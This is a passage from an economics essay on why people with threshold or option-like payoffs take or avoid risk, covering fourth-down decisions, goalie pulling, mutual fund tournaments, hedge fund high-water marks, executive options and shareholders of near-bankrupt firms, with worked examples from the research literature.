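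But below sixth place the extra risk shrank, and after seventeenth place it disappeared. Genakos and Pagliero attribute this to the small chance of catching the leaders from so far back. Someone who cared only about a medal would take even a small chance, though, so lifters near the bottom probably also care about other things, such as finishing a few places higher. Fund managers, who also compete on rank, may have similarly mixed motives.

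### Why coaches hold back

American football offers evidence that teams can be cautious even when taking a risk is better on average. A team has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards. On the fourth, it can kick the ball away, kick for points or try to gain the remaining yards. If it tries and fails, the opponent gets the ball where the play ended. *Do Firms Maximize?* (Romer 2006) compares teams' choices with the ones that would have given them the best chance of winning. An earlier version, *It's Fourth Down and What Does the Bellman Equation Say?*, covers nearly all regular-season games from 1998 to 2000. Romer estimated the value of having the ball at each point on the field, then used those estimates to compare the average payoffs of kicking and of trying for the yards.

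Teams kicked far too often on fourth down. On his estimates, a team at midfield should usually try for a first down if it needs five yards or fewer, and a team on its own ten-yard line should try if it needs three or fewer. Early in the game, teams almost always kicked. With so much time left, the choice that gains the most points on average is also roughly the one that gives the best chance of winning, so coaches were turning down a gamble that was good by either standard. A weakness of the estimates is that teams seldom try on fourth down, so it is hard to know how often they would succeed if they tried more.

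Romer suggests that coaches may care about how their chance of winning changes during the game as well as the final result. A coach who hates to see that chance drop will avoid a gamble that could visibly reduce it. Asness and Brown suggest that clubs reward coaches for looking competent, which is not quite the same as winning, and that people notice a bad outcome more when it follows an unusual decision. A coach who is two goals down with ten minutes left, pulls the goalkeeper and loses 5–0 will face harsh criticism, while one who waits until the last minute and loses 2–1 can say that the team played well and was unlucky.

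In 2009, Patrick Roy, a former star goalkeeper, was coaching a Canadian junior team that was three goals down in the last period. When the opponents had two players sent off, he pulled his goalkeeper with more than twelve minutes left. The opponents soon scored into the empty net, and some fans called the decision stupid on the radio. Beaudoin and Swartz simulated this situation with NHL scoring rates. Pulling the goalkeeper whenever the opponents were short of players earned 0.081 points on average, against 0.066 for the usual practice. They caution that junior teams score more, so Roy's move may have come too early in his own league.

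Even with a threshold payoff and years of data, a coach can fail to maximize the chance of winning, because the coach's own reward depends on more than the result.

Teams have started pulling the goalkeeper earlier, though the change has been slow. TSN (2018) says that teams one goal down used to do it with about 70 seconds left, and dates the first big change to the 2014–15 season, around the time that research on the timing began to spread publicly. The data analyst Meghan Hall, whose figures appear in The Spokesman-Review's *Here’s why the Kraken and other NHL teams are pulling goalies earlier*, found that the average time left rose from 1:13 in 2013–14 to 1:37 in 2021. Over the same period, the share of one-goal deficits that teams erased with the goalkeeper out rose from 13.5% to 18.1%, although earlier pulling may not be the only cause. The 2021 average is still only about half of the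 three minutes that Beaudoin and Swartz tested, and about a quarter of the time that Asness and Brown recommend.

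## Fund managers who are behind at mid-year

A mutual fund pools savers' money and invests it, and investors compare funds by their calendar-year returns. The company that runs a fund usually charges a fixed percentage of the fund's assets, so it earns more when new money comes in. In the 1990s this fee was typically 0.25% to 0.60% a year, according to strategy+business' *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*. Ma, Tang and Wang (2024), in *Managerial Incentives in the Mutual Fund Industry*, credit Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison (1997) and Erik Sirri and Peter Tufano (1998) with showing that the funds with the best results attract a disproportionate share of new money, while poor funds lose relatively little.

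A fund company's income is nearly flat across the bottom of the rankings and rises steeply at the top, like the payoff of an option. The tournament hypothesis holds that a fund behind its rivals at mid-year will therefore raise its risk more than a fund that is ahead. If the gamble succeeds, the fund attracts new money, and if it fails, the fund moves from one poor rank to another and loses little income.

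The manager's own pay can add to the incentive to take risk. In a scheme that strategy+business describes as typical, a manager who finishes in the top quarter gets a bonus equal to a full year's base salary, one in the next quarter gets half of that, and everyone below the median gets no bonus. The expected bonus is half the salary times the sum of the probability of beating the median and the probability of reaching the top quarter. A manager just below the median has no bonus to lose, the same as one in last place.

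### A threshold that moves with rivals' choices

A saver who needs 100 dollars has a fixed threshold, but in a contest for first place the threshold is the rivals' best result, which depends partly on how much risk they take.

Suppose one manager leads another by 3 percentage points at mid-year. Neither has any skill, so each one's return over the rest of the year follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation the manager chooses, from 0 to 10 points. If the trailing manager takes the maximum risk and the leader takes none, the leader wins 62% of the time. If the leader also takes the maximum, that falls to 58%. So the leader should take no risk, which *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024) calls locking in.

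With a second rival, also 3 points behind and also taking the maximum risk, the leader wins only 38% of the time by locking in, because either rival may have a lucky half-year, and 42% by taking the maximum risk. With a lead of 10 points, locking in is better again, at 71% against 63%. Chen and colleagues prove that with several competitors everyone starts the year at maximum risk, those behind stay there, and the leader cuts risk only if the lead is large enough. Trailing funds in this model are already at maximum risk, so only the leader's behaviour changes at mid-year.

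Other assumptions reverse the prediction. *Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints* (Basak and Makarov, 2010) models managers who can hold only a share and a safe bond, and whose inflows grow ever faster as they pull ahead of the average fund. These managers gain by being as different from the average as possible. Suppose the average fund has 100 dollars, half of it in the share, and the share then moves by 10%, so the fund moves by 5 dollars. A leader with 105 dollars moves by 10.50 if it holds only the share, a difference of 5.50 from the average fund's move, and does not move if it holds only the bond, a difference of 5. For a laggard with 95 dollars, the difference is 4.50 with the share and 5 with the bond. The leader therefore buys the share and the laggard buys the bond, so the leader has the more volatile portfolio.

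A laggard who holds the bond is still gambling, since he gains on the others if the share falls and they lose money. In a contest for rank, the risk that matters is that of earning a different return from the others. Fund researchers measure it by tracking error, the standard deviation of the gap between a fund's return and that of its benchmark, usually a market index. Hsiu-lang Chen and George Pennacchi (2009) found that trailing funds raise their tracking error but not necessarily their total risk, as Chen, Hughson and Stoughton note. Most of the other tests measure total volatility, so they could miss this kind of gamble.

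### The first test and its critics

Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, studied 334 growth-oriented American funds from 1976 to 1991. They treated each year from 1980 as a separate contest and split the funds at the median return for January to July. They then split the funds again at the median ratio of return volatility after July to volatility before. If managers ignored their rank, each of the four groups would contain about a quarter of the funds.

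More often than chance would predict, funds that were behind at mid-year had a high ratio of later to earlier volatility, and funds that were ahead had a low one. Brown and colleagues also found that the pattern grew stronger over time, as the industry expanded and investors paid more attention to performance. The comparison is relative, so if markets calm down in the autumn, a trailing fund can still fit the pattern if its volatility falls less than a leading fund's.

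The test used monthly returns, which left only five observations for the period after July. A standard deviation estimated from five returns is typically off by about a third. When Busse (2001) repeated the test with daily returns in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, the effect disappeared. He attributes the difference to correlation between a fund's returns on consecutive days, which biases volatility estimates based on monthly data. However, according to Jans and Otten (2005), in *Tournaments in the UK Mutual Fund Industry*, Goriaev, Nijman and Werker concluded that tests on monthly data handle this correlation better than tests on daily data.

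Returns also don't show whether a fund became more volatile because its manager bought riskier shares or because the shares it already owned became riskier. Elton, Gruber and colleagues (2009), in *The effect of holdings data frequency on conclusions about mutual fund management*, therefore examined the monthly holdings of 215 American share funds between 1994 and 2005. For each month, they calculated how volatile that month's portfolio would have been over the previous three years.

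Elton and colleagues found that funds that were ahead after July raised their risk and funds that were behind reduced it, the opposite of what a tournament would predict. Volatility in the last five months was 1.03 times its earlier level for the tenth of funds with the best returns, and 0.95 times for the worst tenth. Funds barely changed the split between cash and shares, so the change in risk came from which shares they held. The sample contains only funds that chose to report every month, which were still a minority in 2005, though the study found no difference in performance between them and similar funds that reported quarterly.

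### Sorting bias

Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, showed that the standard test can indicate tournament behavior even when no manager reacts to rank. Sorting funds by first-half returns also sorts them by first-half risk, and unusual levels of risk tend to return to normal.

Suppose 100 funds normally run at a volatility of 15%. In the first half of the year, 50 happen to run at 18% and the other 50 at 12%. In the second half, all return to 15%. If the market rises in the first half, the riskier funds will mostly do better, so suppose 35 of them are ahead at mid-year, along with 15 of the safer funds.

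| | Volatility fell from 18% to 15% (ratio 0.83) | Volatility rose from 12% to 15% (ratio 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead at mid-year | 35 | 15 |
| Behind at mid-year | 15 | 35 |

A researcher who expects 25 funds in each group would conclude that trailing managers gamble and leading managers play safe, because the chi-squared statistic is 16 and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If the market falls instead, most of the riskier funds end up behind, and the same drift back to 15% makes the leaders look like the gamblers. Studies of different years can therefore reach opposite conclusions even if managers never respond to their rank.

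After correcting for the bias, Schwarz found that managers who were behind at mid-year did raise their risk in the second half, whether the market had risen or fallen in the first. This is probably the strongest evidence for the original hypothesis, because the objection that undermines the original test does not apply to it.

### Fear of dismissal

A trailing manager can also lose their job. Ma and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Chevalier and Ellison, which found that fund companies were more likely to dismiss managers with poor results. Younger managers' jobs depended more on performance, and these managers tended to avoid unusual bets and invest as other managers did.

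Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2008), in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives and Managerial Risk Taking*, argue that market conditions determine whether managers are influenced more by pay or by fear of losing their jobs. After a rise, investors pour money into funds, so a top rank pays well, and a manager who loses one job can easily find another. After a fall, there is little new money to win, companies close weak funds and new jobs are scarce. They therefore expect trailing managers to take more risk in good years and less in bad ones.

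Kempf and colleagues tested whether the effect of mid-year rank on risk-taking depends on the market, using nearly 19,000 yearly observations of the holdings of American share funds from 1980 to 2003. To isolate the managers' choices, they used each share's first-half volatility to measure the risk of both the first-half and the second-half portfolio. In the seven years when the market was down at mid-year, the best-placed managers raised their risk by 1.6 percentage points more than the worst-placed, a difference of about a tenth of the average fund's risk. In the other years, trailing managers raised their risk more. The results were significant in the predicted direction in 17 of the 24 years and in the opposite direction in only one. When all the years were pooled, the effect of rank was about zero.

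This looks like good evidence that fear holds managers back, but sorting bias produces the same pattern. Using the same share volatilities for both halves of the year removes the effect of changes in the shares' own volatility, but it may not remove the tendency of a fund with unusually risky holdings to return to its normal mix. Kempf and colleagues' results held up when they allowed for managers who correct unexpectedly high or low risk. But those results are hard to reconcile with Schwarz's corrected results, which do not depend on the market's direction.

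Managers face a threshold for dismissal below the one for a bonus, so a manager who already expects to lose the job may gamble again. The evidence on managers who are far behind is mixed. According to Elton and colleagues, Chevalier and Ellison's 1997 study found that funds well below the market cut their risk. *Mutual Fund Risk-Shifting and Management Contracts*, by Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan, found that extremely poor performers raised theirs.

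### Bonuses tied to a benchmark

Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan argue that most of this literature has studied the wrong contract, the one between investors and the fund company rather than the one between the company and the manager. Research they cite found that more than 79% of managers had pay linked to the fund's performance against a stated benchmark. These managers earn a bonus for beating the benchmark and face no penalty for missing it, so their pay resembles an option. However, nobody knows the return they must beat until the year ends, whereas a hedge fund's high-water mark is known in advance.

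When a bonus is proportional to the fund's excess return over its benchmark, with no penalty for a shortfall, extra volatility adds most to its value if the fund is level with the benchmark. Suppose the manager raises the standard deviation of the remaining return from 5 points to 6. The average rewarded excess grows by 0.40 points if the fund is level, but by only 0.08 if it is 10 points behind or ahead. A manager paid a flat sum for beating the benchmark would gain nothing from extra volatility when exactly level.

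Among 3,265 American funds, managers close to the benchmark at mid-year raised their risk the most, and the effect faded the further a fund was above or below it. Funds with a clearly stated benchmark in the manager's contract showed the largest shifts in risk, and funds without performance pay showed none. When the researchers assigned benchmarks to funds at random, the effect disappeared. Once they accounted for distance from the benchmark, a fund's position relative to its peers no longer mattered.

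This evidence suggests that many fund managers respond to an option-like payoff rather than to a pure threshold. It also weakens the tournament account, which assumes that inflows rise ever more steeply with performance. Spiegel and Zhang (2013) estimated that the relationship is linear when measured properly, in which case a fund would not raise its expected income by taking more risk at the same average performance.

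### Leaders that lock in

The study by Chen and colleagues uses daily returns from 1999 to 2022. It defines leading funds as the top fifth in each investment style, because inflows were markedly larger above that level. In the second half of the year, leading funds cut their annualized volatility by 0.421 percentage points relative to funds in the middle.

Funds with larger leads cut risk more, as the model predicts. A fund 10% ahead of the edge of the leading group reduced its volatility by 6.31%, and leading funds cut risk more when the researchers measured their position later in the year. Leaders' caution can also explain the results of Brown and colleagues, whose test shows only that trailing funds became riskier relative to leading ones. But a large lead often comes from an unusually risky first half, so some of the cut could be a return to normal risk.

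Trailing funds cut their volatility as well, by 0.337 points compared with the middle group. The model doesn't predict this, and Chen and colleagues suggest that fear of dismissal may explain it.

### How large and how stable the effect is

Funds change their risk often, and mid-year rank accounts for only a small part of these changes. Huang, Sialm and Zhang (2009), in *Risk Shifting and Mutual Fund Performance*, examined 2,335 American share funds from 1980 to 2006. The average fund's volatility was about 18%, and in a typical quarter 27% of funds changed their volatility by more than 2.5 points. Kempf and colleagues found a difference of 1.6 points between the best-placed and worst-placed managers in falling markets, which is smaller than many of these routine changes.

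The direction of the effect varies, as its size does. Brown and colleagues found the effect only in the second half of their period, from 1986 to 1991. Jans and Otten applied the same method to 422 British funds and found the same effect from 1989 to 1996 but the reverse from 1997 to 2003. They suggest that leading managers learned from Brown and colleagues' 1996 paper that trailing managers were gambling, and began raising their own risk to stay ahead. The timing fits, but with only one reversal in fifteen years, many other explanations would fit too, including sorting bias.

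Investors seem to lose when funds raise their risk. Huang and colleagues found that the funds that increased risk the most later returned 2.6% a year less than expected, given the kinds of shares they held, compared with 0.7% less for funds that kept their risk steady. Funds with above-median fees, which gain more from each dollar of new money, were more likely to raise their risk and did worse afterwards. This pattern is consistent with funds gambling for the fund company's benefit, but it could also arise if less skilled managers change their risk more often.

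There is some evidence, mainly from Schwarz, that fund managers gamble when they are behind, but the tendency is weak and hard to measure. Chen and colleagues found that leading funds cut their volatility by only 0.08 points more than trailing funds did.

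## Hedge fund fees and executive stock options below their trigger

Hedge funds invest for institutions and wealthy people, and their managers' pay also resembles an option. *High Water Marks* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and Ross, 1998) describes the usual terms as an annual fee of 1% to 2% of assets plus a performance fee of 15% to 25% of new profits. Profits count as new only above the high-water mark, the highest value the investor's stake has reached, so the manager has to make up earlier losses before earning the performance fee again. About 85% of the funds that reported to one large industry database in 2020 used such marks, according to *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting* (Andrews and Gadgil, 2024).

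Managers' pay can differ greatly depending on whether a fund is above or below its high-water mark. George Soros's Quantum Fund returned 49% before fees in 1995, and its managers earned an estimated $393 million. In 1996 it lost 1.5%, and they earned only the annual fee of about $54 million.

Suppose a fund stands at 80 with a high-water mark of 100 and a 20% performance fee. An even bet of plus or minus 30 leaves the fund at 50 or 110, which averages 80. The manager earns 20% of 10 at 110 and nothing at 50, so the bet raises the expected performance fee from 0 to 1 and lowers the investors' average from 80 to 79. If the fee applied to any gain above 80, the same bet would earn the manager 3 on average, so the high-water mark weakens the incentive to gamble without removing it. A bet of plus or minus 20 would earn the manager nothing, because its best outcome only reaches the mark.

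The bet does not change the average annual fee, because 2% of 50 and 2% of 110 average 1.6, the same as 2% of 80. But if investors withdraw their money after a heavy loss, the manager also loses the annual fee.

### Pricing the fee as an option

Goetzmann and colleagues treat the performance fee as a call option that never expires and whose exercise price rises each time it pays out. For a fund worth S with a mark of H and a fee rate of k, and with investors who don't leave because of losses, they value all future performance fees at

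[kH / (a(1 + k) − 1)] × (S/H)^a.

The part in square brackets is the value of the fees when the fund is exactly at its mark. The factor (S/H)^a is today's value of one dollar paid when the fund first returns to the mark. The exponent a is greater than 1 and falls towards 1 as volatility rises. In the base case, with a volatility of 15%, a is about 2.1, so for a fund at 80 the dollar is worth about 62 cents. At a volatility of 25%, it is worth about 68 cents, because the fund is likely to get back to the mark sooner if it gets back at all.

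The table gives Goetzmann and colleagues' calculations of the value of this fund's future fees. The lower half assumes that investors withdraw everything if the fund falls to 50.

| | Volatility 15% | Volatility 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Investors stay: performance fees | 8.2 | 12.6 |
| Investors stay: annual fees | 16.6 | 15.5 |
| Investors stay: total | 24.7 | 28.2 |
| Investors leave at 50: performance fees | 7.4 | 8.2 |
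| Investors leave at 50: annual fees | 13.8 | 7.5 |
| Investors leave at 50: total | 21.2 | 15.7 |

If investors stay, a manager maximizes the value of the fees by making the fund as volatile as possible, whatever its value. If investors leave when the fund falls to 50, more volatility still raises the value of the performance fees a little, but it nearly halves the value of the annual fees because the fund is likely to close sooner. When Goetzmann and colleagues also let the manager choose a different volatility once the fund had fallen below 75% of its high-water mark, the best choice was to cut volatility from 15% to 8.6%.

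### Why the horizon matters

Jennifer Carpenter (2000) studied a manager who holds a single call option that pays out on a fixed date. Drechsler (2011) notes in a draft of *Risk Choice Under High-Water Marks* that the manager's risk in Carpenter's model grows without limit as the value of the fund falls towards zero. Panageas and Westerfield (2009), in *High-water marks*, studied a hedge fund manager with no fixed end date. By contrast, even a manager who cares only about average fees keeps a constant fraction of the fund in risky assets, however far the fund is below its high-water mark. They conclude that option-like pay makes a manager seek risk only in combination with a finite horizon.

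A manager who leaves at the end of the year gets no performance fee whether the fund finishes at 60, 80 or 95, so further losses don't reduce the manager's pay. A manager who stays has to wait longer for a fee if the fund falls further. Suppose the fund grows by 10% a year and the manager discounts later income at 5% a year. From 80, the fund needs about 2.3 years to reach its high-water mark of 100, so a dollar paid on arrival is worth 89 cents today. From 60, it needs about 5.4 years, and the dollar is worth 77 cents. A bet with equal chances of gaining or losing 20 would either bring the fund to the mark immediately or lower it to 60, making the dollar worth 88.5 cents on average, slightly less than without the bet.

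That depends on the growth rate. If the fund grows by only 3% a year, the dollar is worth 69 cents when the fund is at 80 and 43 cents when it is at 60, and the bet raises its average value to about 71 cents. A long horizon makes a manager cautious only if the fund is likely to recover reasonably quickly without a gamble. This probably explains why Goetzmann and colleagues favour the highest possible volatility when investors stay, even though their contract has no end date either. In their calculation, extra volatility brings no extra average return. Panageas and Westerfield's manager can hold more of an asset that earns more than money in the bank, so the fund grows faster but also becomes riskier.

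A long horizon stops a manager below the mark from taking more risk after losses, but the constant level of risk can still be very high. If interest is zero and there is no annual fee, the manager faces the same problem as an impatient investor with a goal and no deadline, so the best position is the same multiple of wealth, μ/σ² + 2γ/μ, where γ is the discount rate. About 20% of the hedge funds in Goetzmann and colleagues' data closed each year. Adding that to a 5% discount for ordinary impatience gives a γ of 25%. If shares return 6% on average with a volatility of 20%, the manager would hold nearly ten times the fund's assets in shares. From 80, the fund would have about an 86% chance of returning to its mark, and otherwise it would dwindle to almost nothing.

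### Closure and the manager's next job

Drechsler (2014), in *Risk Choice under High-Water Marks*, extends this model so that investors close the fund if it falls to a set fraction of its high-water mark, and the manager then receives an outside payoff, such as the value of starting a new fund. A loss now delays the next performance fee, which pushes the manager towards more risk, but it also brings the fund closer to closure, which pushes the manager towards less.

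In Drechsler's model, the manager cuts risk after losses if the fund would be closed at a value near its high-water mark, or if the manager's outside payoff isn't much better than staying. If the closure point is far below the mark or the outside payoff is high, the manager raises risk after losses, and does so more steeply as the fund nears closure. Panageas and Westerfield's constant level of risk is the boundary between the two cases. Drechsler suggests that the cautious case may help explain why hedge funds cut their risk sharply after losses in 2007 and 2008.

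Investors can also increase a manager's risk-taking by withdrawing money faster once the fund has fallen below some level, because the manager then has less time to get back to the high-water mark. Above that level, the manager becomes more careful.

Models disagree about whether the annual fee encourages risk-taking. In Drechsler's, a higher fee reduces risk-taking because it makes the job more worth keeping. *Hedge fund fee structure and risk exposure* concludes that the fee encourages risk-taking because it insures the manager's income. But funds never close in that paper's main model, so gambling can't cost the manager the fee altogether, and risk rises as the fund falls further below its mark. When the paper adds closure after a large loss, risk either declines as the fund falls or rises at first and then declines. Since closure is common in practice, Drechsler's result seems the better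 guide for most funds. Lan, Wang and Yang (2013), in *The Economics of Hedge Funds*, estimate that the annual fee makes up most of the value of a manager's fees, so it is a large part of what a manager stands to lose.

### What funds below their marks do

Early evidence suggested that hedge fund managers ignored the high-water mark when deciding how much risk to take. Andrews and Gadgil report that Brown, Goetzmann and Park (2001) found that managers did not change their risk in response to a fund's absolute performance, which they attributed to managers' concern for their reputations.

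Later studies found more risk-taking. Aragon and Nanda (2012), in *Tournament behavior in hedge funds*, found that managers tended to raise risk after poor results, but significantly less so when the performance fee depended on a high-water mark. This fits the worked example, in which the high-water mark cut the manager's reward for gambling from 3 to 1.

Aragon and Nanda also found that managers raised risk less when they had a significant amount of their own money in the fund. A manager who owns a fifth of the fund bears a fifth of its losses. If the fund is at 80 and takes a bet with equal chances of leaving it at 30 or 110, it loses 10 on average. The manager's share of that loss is 2, while the expected performance fee is at most 1.

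Their result on closure is harder to reconcile with the theory. Funds in more immediate danger of liquidation raised their risk more, whereas Goetzmann and colleagues' model predicts that a manager close to the closure point should play safe. This may be because a manager who expects the fund to close soon whatever happens has, in effect, a deadline, and playing safe protects future fees only if the manager can still avoid closure.

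Ray (2012), in *The Downside of High Water Marks*, found that funds 10% below their high water marks had more volatile monthly returns, with a standard deviation 0.9 percentage points higher on average. They also earned less for the risk they took and closed more often. The volatility gap may overstate the managers' reaction, because volatile funds are more likely to fall 10% below their marks in the first place.

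Andrews and Gadgil used confidential reports that large hedge funds must file with American regulators. These data are better than those in commercial databases, where funds choose what to report and some hide or smooth bad results. Using 10,274 yearly observations from 2013 to 2022, they measured how each fund's volatility changed between the first and second halves of the year. They controlled for each fund's earlier volatility to avoid the sorting bias that affected studies of mutual funds.

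Funds below their marks at the end of June raised the standard deviation of their monthly returns by about 0.1 percentage points more than other funds did. The effect is small, since the average fund's standard deviation was about 4%. Andrews and Gadgil could not see the marks, so they inferred them from past returns. They also dropped any year with missing monthly returns, which would remove a fund that gambled, failed and closed before December.

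Among the fifth of funds with the worst results by June, those whose investors could all withdraw within a month raised their monthly volatility by 0.2 points more than those whose investors could withdraw nothing in that time. Funds that borrowed raised their risk less than other funds when below their marks, perhaps because lenders were watching them.

Overall, managers with a stake in their own fund responded less to poor results, as Aragon and Nanda had also found. But when Andrews and Gadgil looked separately at the best and worst performers, this difference in the response to rank came mainly from successful managers with a stake taking more risk. Managers with a stake did not clearly take less risk when they were doing badly.

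*Delegated Portfolio Management and Risk Taking of Hedge Funds* also finds gambling for resurrection at low fund values. It notes that a manager who looks several years ahead has no reason to change risk sharply near the high-water mark, but may gamble when the fund is far below it. The evidence therefore fits a mixture of the models better than any one of them.

### Underwater stock options

Companies give executives stock options, usually with an exercise price equal to the share price on the day of the grant. If the share price then falls, the options are underwater. An option's value rises with volatility, but for most choices an executive faces, the value of an option far underwater barely responds to risk, so it gives the executive little incentive to gamble the company's money.

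The table shows the value of an option with an exercise price of 100 and one year left, calculated with the standard option-pricing formula and a zero interest rate.

| Share price | Value at 30% volatility | Value at 40% volatility | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.92 | 15.85 | 3.93 |
| 60 | 0.42 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A share price of 30 has almost no chance of reaching 100 within the year, even at the higher volatility. The executive gains about a cent per option, and any worry about keeping the job or losing money on shares would outweigh that.

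A sufficiently extreme gamble would still be attractive to the executive. If the executive could stake the whole company on a project with a 20% chance of lifting the share price to 150, and the shares would otherwise become worthless, the share price would still average 30 but the option would pay 10 on average. Few executives have such a project available, and boards and lenders would often stop it. A hedge fund manager can come much closer to such a gamble by borrowing more.

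### Why options can make executives more cautious

Executives also differ from the managers in the simplest models because they dislike risk and can't spread it. Much of their wealth depends on one company, and they usually can't sell their options. *Can Employee Stock Options Contribute to Less Risk-Taking* (2019) cites Carpenter, Lisa Meulbroek (2001) and Stephen Ross (2004) for the argument that accumulating options can therefore make managers more risk-averse.

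Suppose an executive has 1 million dollars of other wealth and options with an exercise price of 100. The share price is 130, and a project would move it to 100 or 170 with equal chance, which raises its average to 135. Assume the executive's utility is the logarithm of wealth, so doubling wealth always adds the same amount of utility. With 10,000 options, the executive has 1.3 million without the project, and 1 million or 1.7 million with it. The project gives slightly higher expected utility, so the executive takes it. With 100,000 options, the same project is a much larger personal gamble, and the executive turns it down, preferring a sure 4 million to an even chance of 1 million or 8 million.

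If the share price were 90 and the project would move it to 60 or 130, the executive would have no option value to lose. The project would then be attractive with either number of options, provided the executive held no shares and would keep the job. So the same options can discourage risk when the share price is high and encourage it when the price has fallen.

Ross argues that no pay scheme makes every risk-averse person more willing to take risks. An option has a floor, which encourages risk, but it also changes how wealthy the executive is and how much of that wealth depends on the share price. Either change can outweigh the effect of the floor. Similarly, the manager in Carpenter's model takes enormous risks when the fund has lost nearly everything, but at other times may choose less volatility with the option than without it. Giving the manager more options reduces volatility.

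### Two natural experiments

Comparing firms that grant many options with firms that grant few isn't enough to show whether options make executives take more risk, because a board that wants more risk may grant more options. Researchers have therefore looked for changes in option pay that were unrelated to the risks a firm wanted to take.

In December 2005, an accounting rule called FAS 123R began requiring American companies to record the value of the options they granted as an expense, which most had avoided until then. The rule made options look more costly in the accounts but did not change the incentives they give an executive. Firms cut their use of options sharply. Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012), in *Stock options and managerial incentives for risk taking*, found little evidence that the firms then chose safer investments or financing.

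Other studies of the same rule did find an effect. *The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk* examined oil and gas firms, which can hedge against changes in energy prices. After the rule change, firms that had paid their chief executives in options hedged far more than similar firms that had not used options or had already chosen to expense them. *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe* found that the total risk of affected firms fell by about 8%, mainly because they moved into safer lines of business and closed riskier ones.

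The rule is an imperfect test because many firms that cut options gave executives more shares instead. Shares also change a risk-averse executive's attitude to risk, so the studies measure the effect of the swap rather than of options alone. The hedging result seems the most convincing of the three, because managers control hedging directly, while share-price volatility depends on many other things.

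Shue and Townsend (2013), in *Swinging for the Fences*, used option grants that boards had set several years ahead. Some executives receive a fixed number of options each year, and others receive options of a fixed total value. Suppose two firms, one with each type of plan, both promise a grant worth $1 million, and then share prices across their industry double. The executive with a fixed number now receives options worth about $2 million, while the one with a fixed value still receives $1 million, although neither board has made a new decision. Fixed-value grants also tend to jump when one multi-year cycle ends and the next begins, on a date chosen long before.

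Shue and Townsend found that a 10% increase in the value of new options raised the volatility of the firm's shares by 2% to 6%, for example from 30% to between 30.6% and 31.8%. Most of the increase came from extra borrowing, which makes shares more volatile even if the business is no riskier. This is good evidence that new options encourage some risk-taking. But a new option usually has an exercise price close to the share price, where its value responds strongly to volatility, so the result is weak evidence about executives whose options are far underwater.

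### Repricing

A company can reprice underwater options by lowering the exercise price or replacing them with new options at the current share price. Boards may do this to keep executives who would otherwise leave for a firm offering new options. Repricing also restores the reward for modest risks. In the earlier table, raising volatility from 30% to 40% added 1.04 to the value of an option with an exercise price of 100 and a share price of 60. If the company lowers the exercise price to 60, the same change adds 2.36. At a share price of 30, lowering the exercise price from 100 to 30 increases the gain from 0.01 to 1.18. But after repricing, the executive no longer needs an extreme gamble to earn anything.

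An executive who expects repricing has less reason to avoid a risky project, even before any loss. At 30% volatility, a fall in the share price from 100 to 60 cuts an option's value from 11.92 to 0.42, a loss of 11.50. If the company then reprices the option, it is worth 7.15, and the executive has lost only 4.77.

Hedge fund managers can achieve much the same thing by closing a fund and opening another, whose mark starts at the amount investors put in. If investors move 80 from a fund with a mark of 100 into a new one, which then grows to 100, the new fund pays a performance fee of 4, while the old one would have paid nothing for the same growth. Goetzmann and colleagues note that managers below their marks would prefer to restart this way if they could persuade investors to follow.

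An investor in a fund below its high-water mark can be better off staying with a worse manager. Goetzmann and colleagues describe an investor with 70 million dollars in a fund whose mark is 100 million. Moving to a slightly better manager would add half a percentage point of return a year, but the mark would drop to 70 million and performance fees would start sooner. The investor's position is worth 70.4 million dollars in the old fund and 70.1 million in the new one.

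## Shareholders of firms close to bankruptcy

A company's shareholders also have an option-like payoff. Limited liability means they can lose what they paid for their shares but never have to pay the company's debts. If the company fails, its creditors (the banks, bondholders and others it owes money to) must get all their money back before shareholders get anything, so the debt acts as the trigger level.

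Suppose a firm holds assets worth 100 and owes 100, so its shares are worth nothing if it has to repay today. A project would turn the assets into 160 or 20 with equal probability.

| | Assets | Creditors get | Shareholders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| No project | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Project succeeds | 160 | 100 | 60 |
| Project fails | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Average with the project | 90 | 60 | 30 |

The project loses 10 on average, but the shareholders want it because they gain 30 and the creditors lose 40. Economists call it risk shifting when a decision maker raises the risk, keeps the gains and leaves the losses to someone else.

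### Shares as a call option

*The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities* (Black and Scholes, 1973) introduced the standard formula for option prices, which applies to a company's shares and debt as well as to traded options. Shares are a call option on the firm's assets, and the exercise price is the face value of the debt (San Francisco Fed, *The 1997 Nobel Prize in Economics*, 1998). By repaying the debt, shareholders in effect buy the assets from the creditors, and they will do so only if the assets are worth more than the debt.

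The option values in the table on executives' pay therefore also apply here. If a firm has assets of 100 and owes 100 in a year, its shares are worth 11.92 at a volatility of 30%, and its debt is worth 88.08. If the firm moves into a business with a volatility of 40%, the shares rise to 15.85 and the debt falls to 84.15. Dan Galai and Ronald Masulis described this transfer from creditors to shareholders in 1976.

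Shareholders gain from the move even if it lowers the firm's total value. If the riskier business were worth only 93, the shares would be worth 12.04, slightly more than before, and the debt would be worth about 81.

### How this differs from trying to stay solvent

Shareholders care how much is left after the firm repays its debt, not only whether it can repay. Suppose the firm that holds 100 and owes 100 could instead choose a project with an 80% chance of 110 and a 20% chance of 10, which also averages 90. A probability maximizer would prefer this project, because the firm can repay its debt 80% of the time instead of 50%. Shareholders would prefer the first project, which gives them 30 on average instead of 8.

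Shareholders also differ from a probability maximizer when the firm has slightly more than it owes. As in the earlier comparison of threshold and option-like payoffs, the probability maximizer becomes cautious, while shareholders still want risk until the firm is so far above its debt that they would bear the losses themselves.

Researchers can compare these predictions, because many of the firms they call distressed still have more assets than debts.

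### What distressed firms do

Since Michael Jensen and William Meckling's 1976 paper on conflicts between owners, managers and lenders, theory has predicted that firms will choose riskier projects as they approach bankruptcy. Chen and Duchin call the evidence mixed.

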